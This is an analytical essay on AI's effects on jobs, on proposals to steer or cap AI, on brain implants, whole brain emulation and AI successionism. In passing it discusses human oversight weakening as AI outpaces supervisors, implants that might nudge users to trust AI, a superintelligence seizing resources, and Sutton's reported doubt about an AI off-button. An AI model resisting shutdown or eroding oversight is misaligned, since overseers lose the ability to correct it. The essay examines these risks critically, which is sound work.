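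A newer study finds no sign that AI has raised unemployment among recent US college graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly US government survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, but it was not unusually high compared with earlier summers. Nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

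The two findings are compatible. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, which suggests that growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. The government survey also covers far fewer young graduates than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest change.

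Neither study shows that workers have fallen into the trap. A loss of bargaining power should eventually lower their pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far adjusted employment rather than base pay. The effect on pay could take years to appear, though, if young people can't get the jobs where they would gain experience.

### What counts as augmentation

The payroll study's labels for AI use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic (2026) defines augmentation as collaborative use in which the AI complements the user's abilities. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier.

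In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77% of use by businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on the website. PPC Land reports that automation in this business use fell sharply in the three months before February, while the website's figure barely moved, so the gap had probably narrowed. The business figure is more relevant to employment, because people who chat with Claude at work seldom decide how many people their company hires.

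These percentages depend heavily on which uses count as automation. The index sorts conversations into five types, and Anthropic counts two of them as automation: *directive* use, in which the user gives Claude a complete task, and *feedback loops*, in which the user passes back results such as error messages until the task is done. In the other three, the user develops a piece of work with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used the index's data on 3,364 tasks but counted feedback loops as augmentation, and concluded that 78.7% of AI use was augmentation. Feedback loops made up 32.5% of the total, so counting them as automation reduces augmentation to 46.2%.

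Even a perfect classification of conversations would not show how jobs change. A shop owner who learns bookkeeping from Claude counts as augmented, though her bookkeeper may lose a client. A doctor who has Claude write a routine letter has automated the task, but she may spend the time she saves with a patient. A company can also automate something that nobody did before, such as labelling every document in its archive. The index can show how people use AI, and Anthropic (2026) has added a survey that asks users how they think it is changing their work. To find out whether AI is replacing people, researchers also need to know what happens to colleagues who don't use it.

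### Steering AI towards workers

The best-known programme for changing the direction of AI comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) argues that nothing about the path of AI is inevitable, but that companies are currently choosing automation and intrusive surveillance of workers. The economists reject the comforting side of the taxi example, arguing that simply displacing workers is never good for the labour market, even when those workers are highly paid. A displaced doctor has to find other work, and may compete for it with people who earned less.

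They want governments to tax labour and equipment equally, limit surveillance at work, pay for research into technology that complements workers, and build up enough expertise to advise schools and hospitals on what to buy. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) add in *Rebalancing AI* that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. In World Commerce Review's reprint of the article, their historical model is the century after 1870, when machines drove more than half of American workers out of farming while factories and service industries created new tasks that were safer and better paid.

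The research policy would be harder to check than the tax policy, for which anyone can compare the two tax rates. Officials would have to decide in advance whether a project complements workers, and a program that lets nurses diagnose patients complements nurses but replaces doctors. It would be fairer to judge projects by their results, such as whether the workers affected have new tasks and better pay five years later.

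New kinds of work may not appear where people most need them. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a recent paper in which Autor and his co-authors find that new work emerges where demand is strong and that the higher pay it brings fades over time. They also find that younger, relatively well-educated people do a disproportionate share of it. If so, a lasting fall in hiring of young people would be especially worrying, because they are the ones who usually move into new occupations.

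### Forbidding the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, does not think incentives are enough. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these to a high degree but not all three, because the combination would let machines replace people completely.

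He would enforce this mainly by regulating computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and governments would cap the amount for both training and running AI, partly through security features in the chips. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited "Tool AI" would be protected from this liability, and no one could build or release the riskiest systems without first proving them safe.

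Compliance with this remedy would be the easiest to check, because a training run either exceeds the cap or doesn't. But computing power is only a rough proxy for the three properties, and developers may learn to build more capable systems with the same amount. Regulators would also have to decide how much autonomy is too much, for instance whether to allow an assistant that works alone for six hours and then asks for approval.

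The rule would not prevent the Turing Trap. A program that has no autonomy and only translates can still put translators out of work, and the rule would also allow the diagnostic program in the hospital. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would be highly disruptive, and calls for public and non-profit development and a wider distribution of the benefits. His ban is meant to prevent the loss of human control over civilisation, and is better suited to that purpose.

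Transhumanists would have mixed feelings about Aguirre's proposal. Tool AI fits More's hope for machines that amplify people's abilities. Aguirre also allows that humanity might one day choose to build more independent systems, once it knows how to do so safely. But he lists human bioengineering among the things people have rightly restricted, so a future that is human in his sense may have little room for posthumans.

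### Companies that promise to augment people

Some developers of advanced AI say they share this aim. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Suleyman (2025) announced a Microsoft team that would build extremely capable systems with limited autonomy, mostly for particular fields. He promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away" and keep humanity in control. He acknowledged that less careful developers might move faster, and called for companies and governments to coordinate.

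His main example is medicine. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while doctors solved about 20% at best. He expects that within a few years "medical superintelligence" will perform at an expert level across the full range of diagnosis and be available everywhere.

This result is hard to reconcile with growing human roles, at least for doctors whose main skill is diagnosis. The comparison doesn't show how well doctors and the system do together. But if the system is right 85% of the time and doctors 20%, a doctor who overruled it would usually be wrong, unless she knew a great deal about when it fails. The system could still enlarge the roles of nurses, or free doctors for work that patients value more. But Suleyman doesn't say whose roles must grow, or by how much. If a hospital bought the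 system and stopped hiring junior doctors, Microsoft could still claim that human roles had grown, on the grounds that the remaining staff had more interesting jobs.

His promises to limit autonomy and scope are more useful because an outsider could test them. Microsoft would clearly break the promise on scope if it released one system that performed at a superhuman level in medicine, law and engineering. It could make the promise about roles testable too, by naming the occupations it means and publishing what happens to hiring and pay at the hospitals and firms that buy its systems.

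OpenAI has a similar difficulty. In May 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of augmenting people, but the company's charter aims for machines that outperform them at most economically valuable work. The two aims can be compatible. A company could build a machine able to do most jobs and sell it only as an assistant, and people might prefer a human teacher or nurse even when a machine was better. But a machine that met the charter's target would give employers the option of replacing their staff.

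Altman does not seem to think that augmentation rules out lost jobs. According to Fairlie and Wu, he has said that he expected AI to have displaced more people by now. He can expect displacement and still sincerely hope to augment the people who remain, so rising unemployment alone would not show that he had broken his word. It would be a clearer breach if OpenAI marketed a system to employers on the number of staff it could replace. By promising not to do this, the company would give up a valuable selling point, since wages are the largest item in most of its customers' budgets.

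## Brain interfaces and brain emulation

People who expect machines to outperform them could also try to change themselves. A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a computer, while whole brain emulation would run a model of a particular brain on a computer. Altman and Elon Musk, two of the best-known builders of AI, each helped found a company that works on brain interfaces, partly because they expect AI to surpass people who don't have such aids.

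### The case for a merge

The merge is the proposal that people join with AI instead of competing with it. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman called it "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a larger one. He thought the merge could take different forms, such as putting electrodes in our brains or becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

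Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist and had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. These are all examples of machines influencing people, so they are a poor reason to want a closer connection.

Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, argues that a brain implant would let people communicate with computers faster. He has often said that phones already make people cyborgs, but slow ones, because they have to type their thoughts with their thumbs. He has suggested that for an AI that exchanges data vastly faster, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. In a post of 30 October 2026, reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), he promised that the output of Neuralink's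 first product, Telepathy, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the company's announcements, points out that Neuralink has published no date or figure for this.

Altman has co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI, which Altman runs, was one of the investors, though OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that he co-founded the company in a personal capacity. Merge Labs describes its mission as "to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

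The founders hope to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue by using ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, together with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that no existing gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough, and that enough of the therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The founders say they are planning over decades rather than years, so we can learn little from their laboratory about what people could use if AGI arrived soon.

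### What implants do for patients

Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes on fine threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move her hand, the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons, and software learns to turn this activity into cursor movements. Speech implants work similarly. The person tries to speak, the software estimates which sounds she intended, and a language model helps turn them into words.

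Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026). Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) gives a later count of 26, but its source is a post on X. Seven of the participants had their operations in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that treated them. One of the seven, Sebastian Gomez, is a medical student who lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident and uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day.

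University teams have obtained comparable results. The table includes a typing implant described in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), a study with two participants.

| Implant | What the person tries to do | Words a minute | Share of words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | speak | 62 | 23.8% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | speak | 75 | 5.8% |
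| Neuralink, January 2026 | move ten fingers, each assigned a letter | up to 40 | not given |
| typing study, March 2026 | type on an ordinary keyboard | up to 22 | 1.6% |

Neuralink's speech result is impressive, but it comes from one person's first week with the device. That person has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles. The company has not published a full paper, and ITHome's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that Neuralink has not said what kind of test it used or how stable the result is. The company plans to enrol about six people in the trial, mainly to find out whether the implant is safe over 12 months.

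A slower-moving project at the University of California, Davis, gives better evidence that such a device can change someone's life. A man with ALS used its speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences, according to *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the projects. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he could work full time and did not need researchers present.

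All of this restores abilities that illness or injury took away. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute, and Neuralink is aiming for 140. Its best cursor users match healthy people with a mouse. That is a remarkable achievement for someone who can't move her hands, but a hospital doctor who can would undergo brain surgery and get no better control of the cursor than a mouse already gives her. No regulator has approved Neuralink's implant for general use.

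Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, argues that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum, because the technology that restores a lost function may later create a new one. Contrary Research says that Neuralink also plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe. Norman may be right about the technology, but the balance of risk and benefit changes sharply along his continuum. A person who can't speak has good reason to risk infection or bleeding to communicate at 75 words a minute, but nobody has yet demonstrated a benefit that would justify that risk for a healthy person.

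The closest thing to a merge so far is a prototype that lets a participant in Neuralink's speech trial direct an agent based on Grok, Musk's AI model, to carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the company tried this with one person and has published no figures for accuracy or reliability. The prototype could be very useful to somebody who can neither type nor speak, but a healthy user can give the same orders by voice.

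### Whether the channel is the bottleneck

Musk's argument depends on people having much more to tell a computer than they can type or say. One can test this by measuring how much information people produce. A very fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second at five characters a word. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. But English is so predictable that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the true figure at about one bit. After "The patient was short of brea", for example, the next two letters add almost no information. The typist therefore produces about ten bits a second.

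By the same measure, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about six bits a second, and its target of 140 would be about 12.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, found that many other activities run at similar rates. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate about five bits a second for memorising binary digits, ten for a professional player of the computer game *StarCraft*, and 12 for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded after studying it. A few tasks have higher rates, such as 30 to 50 for recognising objects, but none approaches the speed of an ordinary internet connection. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the reduction happens inside the brain. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about ten bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

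Given their figures, the progress of implants so far is weak evidence for Musk's forecast. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that three people in a 2017 study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second. Several of Neuralink's participants have since reached 8 to 10 bits a second on a cursor task, and one has passed 10. On such a task, a person who correctly clicks one square a second on a grid of 1,024 produces ten bits a second, because log₂ 1,024 = 10. Implants have caught up with healthy hands in less than ten years. But if the remaining limit is how fast a person can decide what to click, adding electrodes will not continue the trend.

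Paradromics, a rival company, reports a much higher figure for its implant, more than 200 bits a second. In an experiment described in a Paradromics (2026) poster, researchers played short tones to sheep and used the implant's recordings to work out which tone each animal had heard. With tones as short as ten milliseconds, the implant can pick up a great deal of information in a second. Because the sheep only had to hear tones the researchers chose, the experiment shows that the hardware can carry 200 bits a second, but not that any animal can produce information it wants to communicate at that rate.

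Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski rejected the ten-bit estimate in 2025, arguing that it leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. Someone running over rough ground continually adjusts dozens of muscles without choosing each movement. This is a fair correction to claims about the whole brain, and it could matter for a robotic arm. It supports Musk's case less, because a doctor explaining her doubts about a diagnosis to an AI does not need to send it the signals that control her posture.

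A better reply is that words may express some thoughts inefficiently. The doctor might picture the shape of a tumour at once but need several minutes to describe it. Implants can't pick up such a picture if they record from only one small area. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from another laboratory that prefers ultrasound, argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread across it. Aleph is encouraged by research in which computers reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. But this research has the same weakness as the sheep experiment, because the eyes supplied the detail. An imagined tumour may contain much less information than one on a screen, and people often discover how vague their mental pictures are when they try to draw them.

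Merge Labs' supporters could also argue that an interface would be useful even at ten bits a second, because it might save effort or delay. OpenAI's case for investing is that people gain whenever they have a more direct way to express what they intend. That is reasonable, but the better an AI is at working out what people mean, the less they need to tell it. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of 1,024. If the AI has prepared good plans, the doctor can make an important choice in a second with a mouse, and she will probably spend far longer deciding which plan is best.

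The same limit applies to information going in. Sending a patient's 100-page record to an implant might take a fraction of a second, but the doctor would still have to understand it. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eyes already carry millions of bits a second into a part of the brain that specialises in interpreting them, so the slow step is making sense of the data. An implant could avoid this delay only by doing some of the interpretation for the doctor, and then it would matter a great deal who controls the implant.

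### Who would control whom

Altman and Musk present merging with AI as a way for people to stay safe as well as useful. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional makes the related argument that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Even if that is true of unaided people, it doesn't follow that people with implants would do better.

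Suppose the doctor supervises a system that diagnoses patients more accurately than she does and a thousand times faster. With a connection ten times as fast as her keyboard, she could give it ten times as many instructions, but she still wouldn't know which of its diagnoses were wrong, so she couldn't improve on them. She would still have to choose between checking a small sample of its decisions and making it wait for her. Hospitals that didn't wait would treat more patients, so she would be under pressure to check less.

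AI can also influence the person using the implant. Speech implants already use language models to fill in what the brain signals leave unclear, and Neuralink's gets about one word in 17 wrong. The company has built a quicker way to correct mistakes, which helps as long as the user notices them. A more capable decoder would produce smoother sentences, but it might do so by replacing what the user was trying to say with what someone like them would probably say. Even when only reading text on a screen, raters in the study by Shi and colleagues deferred too readily to AI models that helped them.

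The danger grows if the device can change brain activity as well as record it. Mikhail Shapiro, another of Merge Labs' co-founders, says ultrasound could do both, and an interface that gave people new senses or memories would have to change brain activity. Altman could barely resist a social media feed, which reached him only through his eyes. The doctor can look away from a misleading message on her screen, but she might not notice if a device made her slightly more inclined to trust its advice.

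A fast connection might still improve safety in some ways. An AI that could detect the doctor's unease before she put it into words might stop and ask what was wrong. If implants made her better at reasoning, she would supervise the AI better. But the AI would respond to her unease only if its builders had designed it to give weight to her wishes, and then it would probably also respond to a typed "stop".

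Altman wants one team whose members care about everyone else, but the main weakness in his argument about two species is that connecting humans to machines doesn't give them shared aims. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* points out that the team would be very large, since it would include all machines as well as all humans. If most members were more capable than people, people's safety would depend on whether the machines really cared about them. The merge therefore requires a solution to the alignment problem and can't replace one.

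### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

If human thought is the bottleneck, people could keep pace with AGI only by thinking faster. Whole brain emulation would in principle allow this, because a model of the doctor's brain could run at whatever speed the computer permitted. At 1,000 times normal speed, she would live through a year in under nine hours. Bostrom adds in his 2005 essay that an emulated person could keep back-up copies in case of accidents, travel as information at the speed of light, and live either in virtual reality or in the physical world through a robot body.

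Brain emulation would combine imitation with enhancement. An emulation would copy a doctor so exactly that, according to its supporters, she would gain any abilities added to it, whereas an AI that copies her diagnoses does nothing for her.

The standard technical study is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It divides the work into three steps.

1. Scan the brain. With current methods, this means preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope, which destroys the original.
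2. Reconstruct it from the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (the connections through which it signals to other neurons) and estimates how each neuron and synapse behaves.
3. Simulate it. A computer calculates how activity spreads through the network from one moment to the next, and supplies a simulated body and surroundings.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include, which nobody knew in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore gave estimates for several levels of detail, along with the year when they expected $1 million to buy a powerful enough computer for each.

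| Smallest thing that the model represents | Operations a second | Year expected |
|---|---|---|
| groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| the signals of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most participants in a workshop held for the study expected that an emulation would need a level between the second and fourth rows, which differ in computing power by a factor of ten million. The dates have proved optimistic even for the second row. In 2022, Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first machine officially confirmed to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second. That much computing power can now be bought, but no one has an emulation to run on it. Scanning and reconstructing a brain are the harder problems.

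### A wiring diagram is not a working copy

The fruit fly's brain is the largest that researchers have mapped completely so far. In October 2024, the international FlyWire project published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many. In 2025, another team released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

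Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the female fly's wiring. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and assumed that connections with more synapses were stronger. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Most of the predictions they checked in live flies were correct. The crude model did better than one might expect, which shows that wiring alone contains a lot of information about behaviour.

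But the model is not a copy of a fly's mind. Its neurons are silent until somebody activates them. It leaves out hormones and many other chemical signals, so it doesn't get hungry, and its connections never change, so it can't learn. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986, no one has yet built a model that reproduces everything the animal does. Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet, but they don't directly show how strongly one affects the other or how that changes with experience.

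Researchers are now trying to record activity and wiring in the same tissue. In the MICrONS project, published in April 2025, they recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that contained them. The map includes more than 500 million synapses. Such data should help scientists learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections. A human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of the sample. Images of a similarly sized piece of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

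*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording brain activity, mapping the brain's wiring and simulating the brain as separate capabilities. Mapping has progressed fastest, largely because AI now does most of the neuron tracing that people used to do by hand. Even a complete human connectome, however, might not be enough for engineers to build a simulation that thinks.

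A fair test of emulation would be to teach a fly to avoid a certain smell, scan its brain, and see whether a model built from the scan avoids that smell without further training. The model would have to reproduce something that this fly had learned and others had not. Until a model passes this test, researchers can claim at most to have uploaded a typical member of a species, which is much less than a person would need to survive as an emulation.

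### Safer minds, or a shortcut to AGI

Emulation appeals to some people who worry about AGI because an accurate copy of a kind and honest doctor should be kind and honest too. Her colleagues would have decades of evidence about her character, whereas developers have only months of tests on a new AI model. A thousand copies of trusted researchers, running at high speed, might also do a lot of safety work before anyone built a less human mind.

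However, good motives might not survive the change. At 1,000 times normal speed, the doctor would wait about six weeks of her own time for a reply that took somebody else an hour. She might become lonely, or contemptuous of people who seemed hardly to move. She would also have powers that no human has had, including the ability to copy herself. Early emulations might be worse off, because if engineers left out some of the brain's chemistry, they could create a person with a severe mental illness. That would be cruel to that person and possibly dangerous to others.

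Emulation research could also lead to AGI if engineers learned the brain's most useful methods long before they could copy a whole person, and built those methods into an AI without human motives. As a precedent, studies of the visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s inspired the neural networks that later enabled computers to recognise images. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered this possibility a serious objection to speeding up emulation research. He added that even if emulations came first, they might build AGI afterwards, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

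Both the hope and the fear have weakened since then. Developers built today's most capable AI systems without any brain scans. Neuroscience could still supply a missing idea, but AGI no longer seems to depend on one. Researchers have not yet emulated a worm, so they also seem unlikely to emulate a human being before AGI arrives. If human emulation becomes possible, it may well be because AGI helps to invent it, and emulated people would then arrive too late to make the first AGI safe.

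### Whether the copy is the same person

Suppose the doctor is dying and agrees to a scan that destroys her brain. The computer starts, and a voice says it remembers the operation and is delighted to have survived. Many philosophers have held that a person continues to exist if her memories, character and intentions do, and on that view the voice may be right. Others believe that a person is a living animal, which would mean that the doctor is dead and someone else has her memories.

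The first view is hard to defend if the scan leaves her brain unharmed. The doctor gets up and goes home, while the emulation wakes in the computer with the same past. They are two people whose experiences will now differ, so they can't both be the one person who lay down in the scanner. Most people would say the doctor who went home is the original. But if the emulation is only a copy in that case, it is hard to see how destroying her brain would turn it into her.

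The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted much of this reasoning, but argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, even where it does not amount to being the same person. The doctor could then regard her emulation as about as good as survival. Bostrom similarly says in his 2005 essay that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves lived on and flourished. He also argues that adding new capacities threatens identity less than losing old ones, since education transforms people without ending their lives. This argument is convincing for an implant that improves the doctor's memory, but it doesn't help with emulation, where the doubt is whether she would still exist to receive the additions.

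A gradual process might reassure her. Surgeons could replace one neuron at a time with an artificial part that did the same job, while she stayed awake and talked to them. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this the safest form of uploading, because there is no point at which she seems to stop and somebody else begins. But once the last neuron is replaced, she has the same kind of brain that the destructive scan would have produced in an afternoon. Unless the speed of the change matters a good deal, the two procedures are either equally safe or equally deadly.

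Whether an emulation is the same person as the original has practical consequences for transhumanists. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing everybody on Earth and replacing them with six billion new, very similar people. He says this would be plainly wrong because human beings are not disposable. If emulations are new people, uploading everyone by destructive scanning would come close to doing this, except that the victims would have volunteered in the false belief that they would survive.

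Because the question is so uncertain, the timing of an upload matters. If the theory behind emulation were mistaken, a doctor with a day to live would lose very little, while a healthy 30-year-old might lose 50 years. Altman appears to have chosen the cautious option. Torres (2026) reports in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies.

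Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that a merge by uploading would be a kind of extinction, because digital people would belong to a new species and humanity would disappear even if the plan worked. The doctor might not care which species she belonged to if she was still alive and still loved her family. If uploading does not preserve her, the objection is that she has died, whatever species her upload belongs to. The article also predicts that emulated people would share memories until they merged into a single "hive mind". They might, but the technology would not force them to, and many would presumably want to keep their thoughts private.

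### Who would own the computers

Torres's political objection is harder to answer. Torres asks who would own the machines running digital minds, and whether poor people would be allowed to join. Torres has no doubt that they would be excluded, because the billionaires who control the technology live in gated communities, build bunkers and want to stay apart from everyone else. If so, the merge would fail Bostrom's condition of wide access.

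The prediction is too confident. Rich people's bunkers are weak evidence of what their companies will sell, and a company can usually make more money from a billion customers than from a thousand. Merge Labs says it wants its interfaces to be accessible to anyone. Truthdig adds that, according to Altman, AI would enslave people who refused to merge, but this goes further than his remark. He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and he was talking about humanity as a whole.

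Even so, high prices could exclude most people for a long time. Neuralink covers the costs of participants in its trials, but somebody will have to pay for the operation and years of maintenance once the trials end. If brain interfaces made people much better at their jobs, the first buyers could use their higher earnings to stay ahead, and others might feel forced to have surgery to compete. For example, a doctor whose hospital hired only people with implants would have less of the freedom to choose enhancement that the *Declaration* supports.

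An emulated person would also need a computer for as long as she lived, and she would probably have to work to pay for it, competing with copies of herself and others. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. The emulations would be in an extreme form of Brynjolfsson's trap, extraordinarily capable but with almost no bargaining power.

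The owner of the computer would also have more power over her than any employer has over a worker. He could pause her, delete her, or copy her and make the copy work without her consent. Truthdig raises the possibility that a dictator might torture digital people forever, since software doesn't age. Ordinary people can at least leave a bad job, and a tyrant can't hurt them after they die. Cheap emulation would therefore not satisfy Bostrom's condition unless emulated people also had legal rights over their own copies and a guarantee that nobody could switch them off for missing a payment.

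## Whether artificial successors would fulfil transhumanist values

An emulated doctor would start out with a living person's memories. Some people hope instead for a successor that was never human, an artificial mind that would take humanity's place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. Most people would probably find the idea repugnant, but it starts from beliefs that many transhumanists share, so transhumanists need to know where they disagree with it.

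### The successionist argument

The reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. Minds and their experiences make the world valuable, and it doesn't matter in itself whether a mind runs on cells or on chips.
2. Artificial minds could have many more good experiences than humans, or much better ones.
3. A future that contains more of what is valuable is better than one that contains less.
4. It would therefore be a gain if artificial minds took over, even if humans disappeared.

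Transhumanists can't easily object to the claim about cells and chips. The *Declaration* extends concern to future artificial minds, and anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation already believes that a computer can support a conscious mind. They also can't easily deny that experiences better than ours are possible, because that possibility is Bostrom's reason for wanting to explore the posthuman realm.

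But the premises support creating artificial minds, not getting rid of human ones. If more good minds are better, the best future would have both kinds, unless they compete for something scarce. Sunlight is a fair test, since a civilisation of machines would need a lot of energy. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so even by the successionists' own standards, very little would be lost if artificial successors left the planet to humans and used the rest.

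A superintelligence might not spare Earth the sunlight it needs, even though that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky has compared hoping that it would to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune. But his warning is about what such a machine would do, and it gives no reason to welcome the result.

People also mean different things by machines "taking over". In the milder version, humans go on living but machines make the important decisions. In the stronger version, only machines are left to experience anything. Someone could accept either outcome without accepting the other.

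### From mind children to bootloaders

The idea is as old as the word "transhumanism". The anthropologist Abou Farman points out in *Transhumanism* (2022) that Julian Huxley's 1957 essay of the same name begins with the universe becoming conscious of itself, and makes humanity responsible for helping the universe realise its potential. In this account, humans direct the process but are also a means to something larger than themselves.

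In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which human culture could keep evolving without human bodies. He thought the machines would eventually leave, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an aged parent. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also described how people might move their minds into computers and join them. But a historian could know everything about an abandoned village without keeping it alive, and Moravec's machines might remember humanity in the same way.

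Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, argues that succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no government or organisation can impose one plan on humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or people augmented by AI will succeed present humans, but he leaves open which of the two it will be, and transhumanists care most about that question.

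The four steps also don't show that succession would be good, even if it is inevitable. Death from old age has been inevitable so far, but transhumanists don't welcome it. Sutton therefore argues separately that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars, then planets and life, and is now entering an age of designed beings. In a talk on *The future of AI* (2026), he said people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He says living things reproduce without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. This contrast is doubtful for current AI, because developers don't fully understand the systems they train.

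Sutton often compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified, but they also don't give newborns power over other people. Patel told Sutton that kinship was not enough to reassure him, since the Nazis were human too and he would not want to give power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that he is open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that people might have wanted to know more about it before supporting it.

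By the end of the conversation, Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a bigger concession than it sounds, since few people will have chosen succession if it happens because nobody can stop it.

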